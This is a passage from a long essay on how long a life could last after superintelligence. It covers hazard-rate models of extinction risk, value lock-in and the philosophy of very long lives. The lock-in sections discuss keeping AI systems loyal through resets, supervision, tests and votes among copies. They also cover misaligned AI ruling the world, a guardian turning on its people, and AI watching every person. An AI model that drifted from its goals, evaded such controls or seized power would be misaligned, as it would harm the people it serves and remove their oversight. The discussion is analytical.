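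He also considers future centuries that are worth more than the present one, perhaps because more people live in them. If the value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%. This growth makes the future more valuable without making it last longer, so it wouldn't help a person who hopes to live through it.

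He then adds a time of perils to the model, a period in which the risk is 20% a century before it drops permanently. The next table gives the average time civilisation would last, calculated with his formula.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Average survival if later risk is 1% a century | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 64% | 6,500 years | 64,000 years | 640,000 years |
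| 500 years | 33% | 3,500 years | 33,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 11% | 1,400 years | 11,000 years | 110,000 years |
| 2,000 years | 1.2% | 510 years | 1,500 years | 12,000 years |
| 5,000 years | 0.001% | 400 years | 400 years | 410 years |

A long future requires both a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

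How short the period must be depends on the present risk. At 1% a century, civilisation would have a 60% chance of getting through even 5,000 years. Forecasts of life after AGI also assume that AI has already gone well, which removes much of the danger. Ord puts the risk from AI that escapes human control at one in ten. Subtracting that from his total of one in six leaves about 7% for this century. At that rate, civilisation would have nearly an even chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 11% in the table.

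### Would the risk really fall?

Technology has created most of the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad points out that this alone suggests that risk will rise, so anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord describes civilisational virtues, such as patience and unity, that humanity as a whole might acquire even if individuals change little. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how these virtues would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people, slightly more than the United States has, might care only about its own citizens. Joining a world government would then make safety at most twenty times as important to it. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1% a century, civilisation would last only about 10,000 years.

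Spreading into space would protect humanity as backup copies protect a digital mind. An asteroid, for example, is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. *High risk, low reward* argues that a settlement on Mars would not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, and that people who could release a lethal pathogen on Earth could probably get it to Mars too. Both are common-mode risks, which the earlier section on backups discusses.

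Distance between stars offers better protection. A civilisation spread over many light-years could have years of warning before a disaster reached its other settlements, assuming nothing travels faster than light. Thorstad accepts this but says that settling other stars will take many millennia, which is too long to help if the risk is 20% a century. Settlement is a stronger reason for optimism if the present risk is low, because it could then keep the risk down over the very long run. Humanity would still have to survive the first few thousand years without it.

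Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason for the risk to fall in a 2020 paper, which Thorstad considers among the best arguments for a time of perils. In Aschenbrenner's model, workers produce either ordinary goods (C) or safety (H), and the risk at any time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where δ, ε and β are constants. More consumption raises the risk and more safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so it makes sense to move workers into safety. The risk may rise for centuries before it falls, but it can eventually fall exponentially. Its total is then finite, and civilisation has a substantial chance of surviving for billions of years. This holds as long as consumption doesn't increase the risk much faster than safety reduces it.

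Thorstad has two main objections. The first is that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered pandemics and hostile AI, come from technology rather than consumption, so the proofs may not apply to them. Moving workers into safety also does little if safety needs new technology that is itself dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct one at Earth. His second objection is that the model assumes people spend the best possible amount on safety. In reality, each country would prefer others to pay, and much of the benefit goes to future generations, who have no vote.

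Long lives would weaken this second objection. Someone who expects to live another 10,000 years would lose far more in a catastrophe than someone with 40 years left, so selfish voters would have much better reasons to pay for safety. Each country could still leave others to pay, and some dangers might be impossible to reduce however much anyone spends.

### An AI that guards against threats

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks. *High risk, low reward* mentions this only in a footnote and sets it aside as too large a subject for one paper. For life after AGI, this is the most important of the arguments, because it applies to the dangers that space settlement leaves in place. AI systems could check every order for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and design countermeasures as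 quickly as anyone could design weapons. They could do this everywhere at once, without breaks or staff turnover.

But the guardian could also fail. Suppose it cuts all other risks to 0.01% per century but has a 0.1% chance per century of breaking down or turning on the people it protects. Civilisation then lasts about 91,000 years on average, and reducing the other risks further would barely help. Several independent guardians might be safer, but they could come into conflict. The next section, on lock-in, discusses whether a guardian could keep its original purpose for millions of years.

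This argument makes a sharp fall in risk quite plausible if superintelligence goes well, but it doesn't show how low the risk would get. At a constant risk of 0.1% a century, civilisation would last 100,000 years on average. At 0.00001%, it would last a billion.

### How much uncertainty helps

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) compares spending a million dollars on health programmes that save lives now with spending it to reduce the chance that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. The second option could do far more good, but only while its effect lasts. Tarsney supposes that every year after the first thousand carries a chance r of an event that cancels the effect. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved, or a new civilisation might arise where humanity had died out. He does not choose a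 single figure for r.

He makes cautious assumptions about everything else, including that a million dollars raises humanity's chance of survival by only two in 100 trillion. If humanity spreads through space, spending on survival does more good than spending on health when r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means the effect lasts at least 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012 a year, which means an average of at least 83 million years. Space makes such a difference because a civilisation expanding in all directions reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time.

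These thresholds show how stable the future must be for the spending to be worthwhile. They aren't estimates of how stable it will be. For r itself, Tarsney is reasonably confident only that it is below 1% a year, and he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10^−20. He doubts that solving today's problems would make the total risk fall, because people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry them now. (For the length of a person's life, only the destructive events count. A new intelligent species might restore much of what was lost, but it would not bring anyone back.)

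The case for the distant future becomes much stronger when Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r, because the safest possibilities dominate the average, as in the first section. Assuming that humanity survives the next thousand years and spreads into space, he argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance that r is one in a million or lower at less than one in a thousand. If the same hazard applied to a person's civilisation, that small chance alone would add about 1,000 years to their expected lifespan. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a hazard of one in a billion would add about a million years. Tarsney is uneasy about making decisions that depend on such small probabilities, and they are an even worse guide to how long someone will live.

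*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, also argues from uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Nicholas Stern's well-known estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% a year, is at least ten times too high. Civilisation would survive for an average of 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a rate ten times lower. If the two rates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years. Civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years at Stern's rate but a 61% chance at the lower one, so its chance of lasting longer than that depends almost entirely on the lower rate being right.

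The critique is right that a constant high risk is only one possibility among many, and that a model based on it alone understates the average. Beckstead's point is weaker than it sounds, because even a modest chance of surviving a billion years requires a very high level of safety. For a 10% chance, a constant risk would have to be about 0.00002% a century, almost a million times below Ord's estimate for this century. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that people often greatly overestimate the benefits of reducing existential risk because of errors in their calculations. Giving only the chance of surviving the whole future can obscure how low the risk in each century must be.

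Suppose that, once superintelligence has gone well, there is a 50% chance that the remaining risk stays at 7% a century, a 40% chance that it soon falls to 0.1% a century, and a 10% chance that it falls to one in ten million a century. Civilisation would then last about 100 million years on average, but it would have only a 10% chance of reaching one million years and an even chance of ending within about 4,700 years. If the chance of the lowest risk were 1% instead of 10%, the average would fall to about ten million years. The median would hardly change if the other 9 percentage points went to the middle possibility.

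## Could lock-in keep a good future going?

An AI guardian could protect people for a million years only if it kept its original purpose for that long, and no human institution has lasted anywhere near that long with its purpose intact. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* reviews why past states changed or fell, and argues that AGI could remove nearly all of those causes.

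| Why states changed or fell | Example | What could remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states intervened | Germany lost the Second World War | A world government |
| Leaders aged and died | Successors in the Soviet Union and China changed course | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems in place of leaders |
| New technology favoured new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | A point at which nothing important is left to invent |
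| Coups and revolts succeeded | Soldiers joined in or stood aside | AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials |

An institution without these weaknesses would still need an exact record of its goals, AI systems that kept pursuing those goals, and protection from disasters and enemies.

### Recording the goals

Writing is a poor way to preserve a goal. People still follow the Bible, but nobody can ask its authors about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds instead. An institution's founders could leave emulations of their own brains, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

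These minds would be digital files, so the methods that protect an uploaded person would protect them too. A reply to a reader's question under the online version of *AGI and Lock-in* gives figures for one petabyte of data. At the error rate of ordinary computer memory, a bit stored once has a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. Storing every bit three times and taking a daily majority vote would still leave about two million errors in the petabyte after that time. Storing every bit five times, as in the earlier example of an uploaded mind, would almost certainly prevent them all.

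Keeping copies at several sites protects the data against fires and mistaken deletions. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and someone restores it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site will have a good copy at all times for a billion years. With five copies at each site, preserving one petabyte for that long would take 25 petabytes of storage. On the same assumptions, seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 petabytes, would preserve it about as safely for a trillion years.

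Computing errors are also manageable, because the hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations.

This part of the argument holds if errors are independent and somebody keeps replacing worn-out machines. But error correction only makes a program run as written, and a program that learns can run without errors and still end up with different goals.

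### Keeping the AI systems loyal

An AI system that runs a civilisation has to learn new facts, and learning might change what it values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can shift them. If AI systems work in the same way, protecting one file won't be enough to protect their values. The meaning of the concepts in a goal can also change. An AI system that must preserve democracy, for example, will need to decide how many votes a person with a thousand digital copies should get.

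*AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to limit this drift. The institution could reset its AI systems often, each time to a state it had tested thoroughly. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them debate and vote.

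Voting works very well against random mistakes. If each of 21 copies independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about once in 700,000 cases. But voting can't correct a flaw that all the copies share. A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilisation that wants to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every AI system there shares the weakness in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all accept it and the civilisation starts producing something other than pleasure.

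One answer is for the institution to be extremely conservative. It could confine most AI systems to narrow jobs, forbid anything that resembles philosophy, and even stop technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. The reply to the commenter concedes that this seems like a bad idea. It would also be hard to carry out, since people often need to answer philosophical questions to use new technology safely. The commenter adds that knowing whether lock-in is feasible means little without knowing how much of the future's value it would sacrifice. If the only reliable kind sacrificed 99% of that value, few people should want it.

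All this assumes that someone can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version. They say that developers would only need to align human-level AI, and that a dominant institution could ban competing systems to give itself time for slow and expensive checks. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, perhaps very stably, if developers fail to solve even this version.

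The easy version of lock-in is less helpful to people who are counting on superintelligence to keep them alive. Their guardian would have to either keep control of systems more capable than itself or give up the medical advances those systems could make. A forecast of long lives after superintelligence already assumes that alignment worked once, but lock-in also requires it to keep working through every later upgrade.

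### Surviving disasters and rivals

The last step assumes that one institution has far more military and economic power than anyone else. Natural disasters would then pose little threat to it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared, and biological diseases would not affect them.

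That safety doesn't automatically extend to people. An institution made of machines could survive a five-year winter undamaged while everyone it was meant to protect starved. People would benefit only if the institution's goals included storing food for them, or if they were digital themselves.

To stop human rivals, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If computing became 6 to 300 times cheaper over a decade, as it has in the past, the yearly cost would fall to between about $300 and $15,000. Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't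 control.

The paper lists three exceptions. Aliens might be stronger than the institution, usable resources will eventually run out, and some physical event might disrupt the whole universe. According to the paper, first contact with aliens is probably billions of years away. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, so an institution that controlled all the nearby ones would never meet an outsider again.

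They are confident about storing goals and resisting disruption, and less sure about keeping AI systems loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit they can't list and exclude every possible source of drift. They argue only that lock-in for millions or even trillions of years is feasible, not that anyone will or should attempt it. They also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand.

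### Would anyone achieve that much control?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long-lived AI systems would lead to lock-in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that firms, cities and nations can also live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working well. He adds that immortality isn't enough to take over the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks the argument for lock-in needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and defeats everyone else. The only route he finds remotely adequate is the sudden rise of a single AI system, which he considers unlikely.

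Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, but *AGI and Lock-in* also relies on resets, tests and votes to guard against changing values. These measures protect an institution only while nobody outside can force it to adapt, so his objection about takeover matters more.

Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* raises the further possibility of decay. Firms, empires and legal systems tend to work less well over time. Better competitors can replace them, but a world government has no competitors. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias separates things that wear out from things that people abandon while they still work. Error correction helps only with wear. An institution could keep its founding documents intact for a million years while its hospitals gradually got worse.

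The philosopher William MacAskill describes other routes to lasting control in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks one country or alliance could well become dominant, because AI would speed up progress so much that a small lead would soon become decisive. Even without a dominant power, countries could sign treaties enforced by AI. Each country would build its military and police AI systems to obey the treaty, and the others would inspect those systems to make sure they did.

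An advantage for defenders could also make the division of power permanent. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Groups that happened to be powerful during a short period of settlement could therefore own nearly everything from then on. A lasting defensive advantage partly answers Hanson, because it would allow many rivals to last side by side. But defence would have to keep that advantage through every later invention, and new weapons have eventually overcome past defensive advantages, including those of castles and trenches.

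MacAskill also argues that a ruler wouldn't need perfect control at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As with de Grey's escape velocity for ageing, the chance of lasting depends on how often a stage fails. Lasting a million years would take 17 stages. A government would have about a 17% chance of getting that far if each stage carried a 10% chance of losing power, and about an 84% chance if each carried a 1% chance.

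History so far seems to count against lasting lock-in, since almost nothing in politics has lasted. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He also compares societies to molten glass, which is flexible at first and rigid later. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this second idea contentious. The criticism is fair, because neither comparison is evidence that history will settle. That evidence has to come from the technologies that would make lock-in possible, and nobody has yet built an AI system that anyone would trust for even a century.

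### Long lives and lasting power

Long lives and stable institutions would support each other. Old leaders and voters eventually die, and their replacements often think differently. Forethought's essay cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances more because older scientists die than because they change their minds. Moral progress may work the same way. In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, newcomers replace half the people every 40 years. If people instead died at Bostrom's rate of 0.07% a year, replacing half of them would take about 990 years.

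It is less clear how much ageing limits rulers. *AGI and Lock-in* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. These claims are compatible, because Caplan's is about what a regime believes and Sandberg's is about how long one person stays in charge. If dictators lasted, say, 12 years on average, a gain of four years would mean ageing caused about a quarter of their risk of losing power. Coups, revolts and wars would cause most of the rest.

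An ageless ruler would therefore still lose power fairly soon unless something else removed the other risks. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and giving every post in the government, the police and the army to a copy, which would leave nobody to organise a coup. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that human goals are partly selfish, so a thousand Stalins might each want to be in charge. An AI system designed to obey the original Stalin would suit him better.

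A ruler could also shape the people he ruled. MacAskill expects designers to choose the preferences of most future minds, so a dictator might never need to suppress dissent. People may also fix their own views, for example by making their faith or their loyalty to a party unchangeable. A person who did this at 30 and lived for 10,000 years would still hold the opinions they had at 30. Parents and social pressure could bring about much the same results without a dictator.

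People who expected to live very long lives would have more reason to want stability. Today, a selfish ruler has little reason to care what happens in 200 years, but an ageless one would expect to still be alive. Ordinary citizens would expect the same, and might fear losing their lives in a war. MacAskill adds that giving up control can look reckless from any point of view. A liberal government might worry that fascists would take over later, and a fascist one might worry about liberals.

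Stable institutions would in turn protect long lives. If the political order broke down once every 250 years on average, and each breakdown killed 5% of the population, everyone's annual risk of death would rise by 0.02 percentage points. Combined with Bostrom's 0.07%, this would reduce the average life from about 1,430 years to about 1,110. Someone who hoped to live for a million years, even if they faced no other danger, would need breakdowns this deadly to be at least 50,000 years apart on average, which is ten times as long as cities have existed.

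A stable institution protects people only if it has a reason to keep them alive. Past rulers needed workers and soldiers, but a ruler with enough loyal AI systems would need neither. Even a very secure regime could then let its population die out without weakening itself.

### What kind of future would last?

The methods described above would work for almost any set of values. An error-correcting code, for example, can preserve a list of enemies as accurately as a constitution. A society that would last for a million years could therefore be either good or bad to live in.

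A flourishing society could use lock-in to protect itself. It might permanently guarantee some basic human rights, require democratic decisions, or forbid weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have influenced the very distant future in this way. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries, and AI systems might one day enforce a successor to it.

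A society might instead settle permanently for much less than it could have had. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the series that includes his 2025 essay argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target, which humanity could easily miss. A world that missed it might be comfortable for most people and have faults that hardly anybody notices. For someone who mainly wants to stay alive, this outcome could still be excellent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a worse example of survival, in which a superintelligence takes power from humanity but conserves the species, as people have conserved giant pandas.

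### Who would get the long lives?

Treatments that stop ageing may be expensive at first, and a short delay in making them widely available could have permanent effects. If rich people got a treatment in ten years and everyone else got it in thirty, most rich people who are now 70 could live another thousand years, while nearly all other 70-year-olds would die before the treatment reached them. Sharing it more generously later could not reverse those deaths. The same delay would matter much less for people who are now 40, because most of them would live long enough to receive the treatment.

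Wealth could also stay with the same people. At present, owners die, and taxes, heirs and bad decisions gradually break up their fortunes. Owners who never died and had superintelligent advisers might keep theirs indefinitely. Forethought's essay considers ways to divide up the stars. If settlers could claim whatever they reached, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything, and an auction would favour the richest. Anyone born later would have to buy or rent from them. A digital person without property would depend on an owner even for the computer that ran their mind, so poorer people could have shorter lives.

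This isn't inevitable. A society with enormous resources could give everyone enough to live on for a very long time with a tiny share of its richest members' wealth, and a fair first division would be as hard to overturn as an unfair one. The rules in force when settlement begins could therefore matter more than thousands of years of later policy.

### Very long bad lives

Some locked-in futures would be far worse than death. MacAskill argues that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He worries that such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. Moral improvement would also be less likely than in a free society, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

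Several limits on the harm a tyranny can do would be gone. Tyrants and their prisoners now eventually die, but with advanced medicine or backup copies, they wouldn't have to. If a digital prisoner deleted himself, a jailer could restart him. And if star systems were easy to defend, that would protect the worst societies from conquest as well as the good ones, so nobody outside could rescue the victims.

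Zerner left this possibility out by counting a dystopia as zero years, which is valid only if people in it are free to die. Suppose someone has a 99% chance of 1,400 good years and a 1% chance of a million bad years, each as bad as a good year is good. The good outcome adds about 1,400 years to the expected total and the bad one subtracts 10,000, so the total is heavily negative even though the person will almost certainly have a good life.

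Nobody knows how likely such a future is, and a figure of 1% is only an illustration. A ruler might well have no interest in keeping victims alive for so long. But anyone who gives great weight to a small chance of a million good years has to give great weight to a small chance of a million bad ones too.

### Leaving a way to change course

An institution could stay stable in most respects while allowing a few approved kinds of change, such as those made through democratic voting or moral reflection (*AGI and Lock-in*). Nobody could overthrow such an institution by force or by corrupting its AI systems, but its citizens could still amend its laws. In his 2022 book, MacAskill says that he prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in has to happen, but that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be even better (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part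 6*, 2023).

A simple model shows a drawback of reversibility. Suppose the founders have a 70% chance of choosing good values. If they make their choice permanent, there is a 30% chance of a bad society that never improves. Suppose instead that later generations can change the values, that good periods last 10,000 years on average, and that people take 1,000 years on average to correct a bad one. In the long run, society is then good about 91% of the time, whatever the founders chose. However, someone who lived for a million years would have to survive about 90 bad periods.

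The model also assumes that people can always recover from a bad period. If one bad period in twenty produced a ruler who made his power permanent, a society that started well would have only about 200,000 good years on average before that happened. So a society that wants to stay able to change needs at least one permanent rule, which is that nobody may make change impossible. MacAskill calls this need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in the "lock-in paradox".

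Hanson sees a danger in this solution. A central power strong enough to prevent everyone else from taking control could take control itself. He also expects values to keep changing, as they have throughout history, even if AI systems do what people want. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* reports his worry that a society determined to prevent such change might never settle other stars, since distant colonies would be hard to control. He would rather accept some change in values. Staying in one solar system would also limit how long anyone could survive, because everyone would be exposed to the same disasters.

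In a society that can reverse its decisions, voters might one day abolish whatever keeps people alive. If the chance of that were one in a thousand per century, life expectancy could not exceed about 100,000 years, however good the medicine. A permanent guarantee of medical care would reduce the risk, but people might also want a permanent right to refuse care.

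## Would a million-year life be worth having, and would it be one person's?

People would need a right to refuse medical care if a very long life became unbearable even in good health. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would always become unbearable. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for three hundred years. She becomes bored, cold and indifferent, and refuses another dose.

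### Williams's dilemma

Williams begins with the reasons people have for staying alive. Someone who expects to be alive tomorrow would prefer not to have toothache then, but that preference gives them no reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up does give them a reason, and Williams calls such desires *categorical desires*. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that a life is worth living only if it contains categorical desires, and that an endless life would not be worth living because it would use them all up.

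Williams argues that acquiring new desires does not solve the problem, because an endless life is worth hoping for only if I am the one living it and it serves aims I have now. Suppose a woman lives for music. If her character stays the same, everything that could interest someone with that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes so much that she forgets music and becomes devoted to tax law, the later woman may be content, but the musician has no desire that gives her a reason to look forward to that life.

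Elina's story is weak evidence for the first half of the dilemma. She is fictional, and she stayed the same while the people around her grew old and died. Her coldness could come from loneliness as easily as from the length of her life, and people could keep their friends if everyone stopped ageing.

### Would people run out of things to do?

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can, from repeatable ones, such as good food, music and sex, which people enjoy again after a suitable interval. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he describes a life that rotates between physics, walks by a stream, dinners with friends, a novel in progress and the piano. He sees no reason why such a life could not continue indefinitely. He adds that ordinary lives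 contain plenty of boredom, and that nobody concludes from this that they aren't worth living.

In *Immortality and Boredom*, Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014) suspect that their opponents picture projects as books in a large but finite library, which a reader with endless time must eventually finish. Some desires may never be fully satisfied. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe, and also mentions love, friendship and self-improvement. The scientist's project may not be endless, however, because a superintelligence might answer most of her questions within a few centuries, leaving her to study answers she could no longer discover herself.

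Fischer also argues that life could still be worth living after every project has run out. He accepts that such a life would have lost its meaning, but compares it to a long flight. A bored passenger doesn't wish for the plane to explode, and still does the crossword and looks forward to the meal.

Fischer borrows another argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If someone in good health could choose every Monday between another week and a painless death, Nagel would always choose the week. So would Fischer, who regards this as equivalent to choosing to live forever. The two choices aren't quite equivalent, because a person who chooses weekly can stop. That difference considerably weakens Williams's case when it is applied to the long lives that medicine or backups might provide. The philosopher A. G. Gorman argues that the best version of Williams's argument shows only that some people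 with an unusual psychology might enjoy living forever, and that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a terrible bet for someone who could never stop living, but someone who could stop would risk only a few dull years.

People who are free to end their lives might do so in a passing despair. A million years contains about 52 million weeks. If the chance of such a death were one in a million each week, people would live only about 19,000 years on average. For an even chance of reaching a million years, the weekly chance would have to be below one in 75 million. A long waiting period, during which the person had to confirm the choice repeatedly, would prevent most of these deaths without forcing anyone to go on living.

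Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that is really dull. Boredom is a state of the brain, and a technologically mature society could presumably abolish it. A man might then spend a thousand years happily counting blades of grass, but many people would still think something had gone wrong. Bostrom replies that novelty already declines steeply within a normal life. A baby learns that there is a world, that objects persist when out of sight, and that other people exist, and no later discovery is as big. Adults still find life worth living, so a further decline need not ruin it.

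Bostrom's other worry in the book is that people would lack purpose, since they would have little practical reason to do anything that machines did better. He suggests that people could adopt goals for the sake of the activity, as golfers do when they accept rules that make it harder to get a ball into a hole. Other goals require a particular person. For example, if a woman promises to write her friend a song, a machine cannot keep the promise for her.

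Switching off boredom brings back the second half of Williams's dilemma, because it changes the person. A small adjustment, comparable to the effect of coffee or a holiday, seems harmless, but one that made the man love grass might not be. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims. That is right for lives of thousands of years, since nobody has lived past 122.

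### Does value depend on scarcity?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a different objection, which applies even to someone who never gets bored. He argues in his book *Death and the Afterlife* that human lives have stages, are threatened by illness and danger, and are too short for everything people want to do. Love, work, achievement and humour, he claims, are values "because of their role in our finite and bounded lives" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He thinks it is reasonable to fear death but that we still need it, a conclusion he calls strange and unsettling.

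People in this debate often mean different things by an immortal life, as another post on IEET points out. Scheffler's argument is about lives that never end, but a million-year life would end. At a 0.07% annual risk of death, nearly everyone would die within ten thousand years. Someone facing that risk would still have reason to be careful and to tell their friends how much they value them.

His point about scarcity could apply in a weaker form, since someone with a million years could put off almost anything. But many things other than time are scarce. A daughter is seven for only one year, and a friend who moves to another star may not come back. Healthy 20-year-olds already treat their time as nearly unlimited, and they don't seem to value love less than 60-year-olds do. His point about stages is harder to answer. If ageing stopped, a person could have 250 careers of 40 years each in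 10,000 years. No bodily change would mark the end of youth or the approach of retirement, so people would need some other way to structure their lives.

Scheffler also argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people outliving us than on our own survival. If so, civilisation's hazard rate affects how good a life is as well as how long it lasts.

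### How much could anyone remember?

A mind with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself, stop changing, or grow. If it has N possible states, it must have been in one of them twice by step N + 1. If nothing from outside affects it, it will then repeat the same cycle forever.

For human-sized minds, exact repetition is too far off to matter. A mind of one or two petabytes has about 10^16 bits, which allows 2 to the power of 10^16 possible states. Even 10^40 years of thought, at 10^17 operations a second, would take fewer than 10^65 steps, a tiny fraction of the number of possible states.

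Near-repetition would come much sooner. A million years contains 365 million days. If a person could tell apart only ten million kinds of day, they would live through each kind about 36 times. Whether they noticed would depend on their memory. If they remembered only the last hundred years and the days came in random order, a given day would have about a 0.4% chance of resembling one they remembered.

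Forgetting could therefore cure boredom. 1000-Word Philosophy lists this among the replies to Williams, since people might regain a desire once they had forgotten satisfying it. But they would then forget most of their lives. *A taste of madeleine* argues that if the brain's capacity is limited, medicine could lengthen physical lifespans while leaving "remembered lifespans" about the same. Someone with room for a hundred years of memories would remember 1% of their life at age 10,000 and 0.01% at age one million.

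A digital mind could add storage instead. If a century of memories took two petabytes, a million years of them would take 20,000 petabytes per copy, which a civilisation with superintelligence could probably provide. Finding the right memory among so many would be harder, and a mind that could do it might no longer think much like a human one.

### One long life or many shorter ones?

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes two relations between a person now and a person later. *Psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, where strong means at least half as many direct links as ordinary people have from one day to the next. An old general may remember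 being a young officer, and the officer may have remembered being a boy, though the general has forgotten his boyhood. The general is then continuous with the boy but only weakly connected to him.

Continuity and connectedness rarely differ much in an 80-year life. Over a million years, continuity could remain intact while connectedness fell to almost nothing. David Lewis described such a case in "Survival and Identity" (1976), using the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. In Lewis's version, new memories replace old ones. At 200, Methuselah remembers hardly anything from before he was 70, and the opinions and character he had at 90 are gone by 220.

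The lecture handout *Lewis* (2001) says that Lewis defines a person as a set of momentary stages that are all suitably related to one another and that is not part of a larger set of the same kind. If the relation lasts for 137 years, the figure Lewis uses for illustration, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a separate person. These people overlap, so at any moment a great many of them share one body and one train of thought. About seven would fit end to end into Methuselah's life, and about 7,300 into a million years.

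This sounds absurd, and *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts it with the standard psychological view, on which continuity is enough to make Methuselah one man throughout his life. Lewis makes it less absurd by counting people who share their present stage as one, so that only one man sits in Methuselah's chair.

If continuity is enough for survival, keeping a mind running keeps the person alive. If Lewis is right, nobody lives for a million years unless they keep enough of their memories and character for that long, however many backups they have. But anyone who kept their character fixed would face the boredom that Williams predicted.

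### How much should someone care about their distant future?

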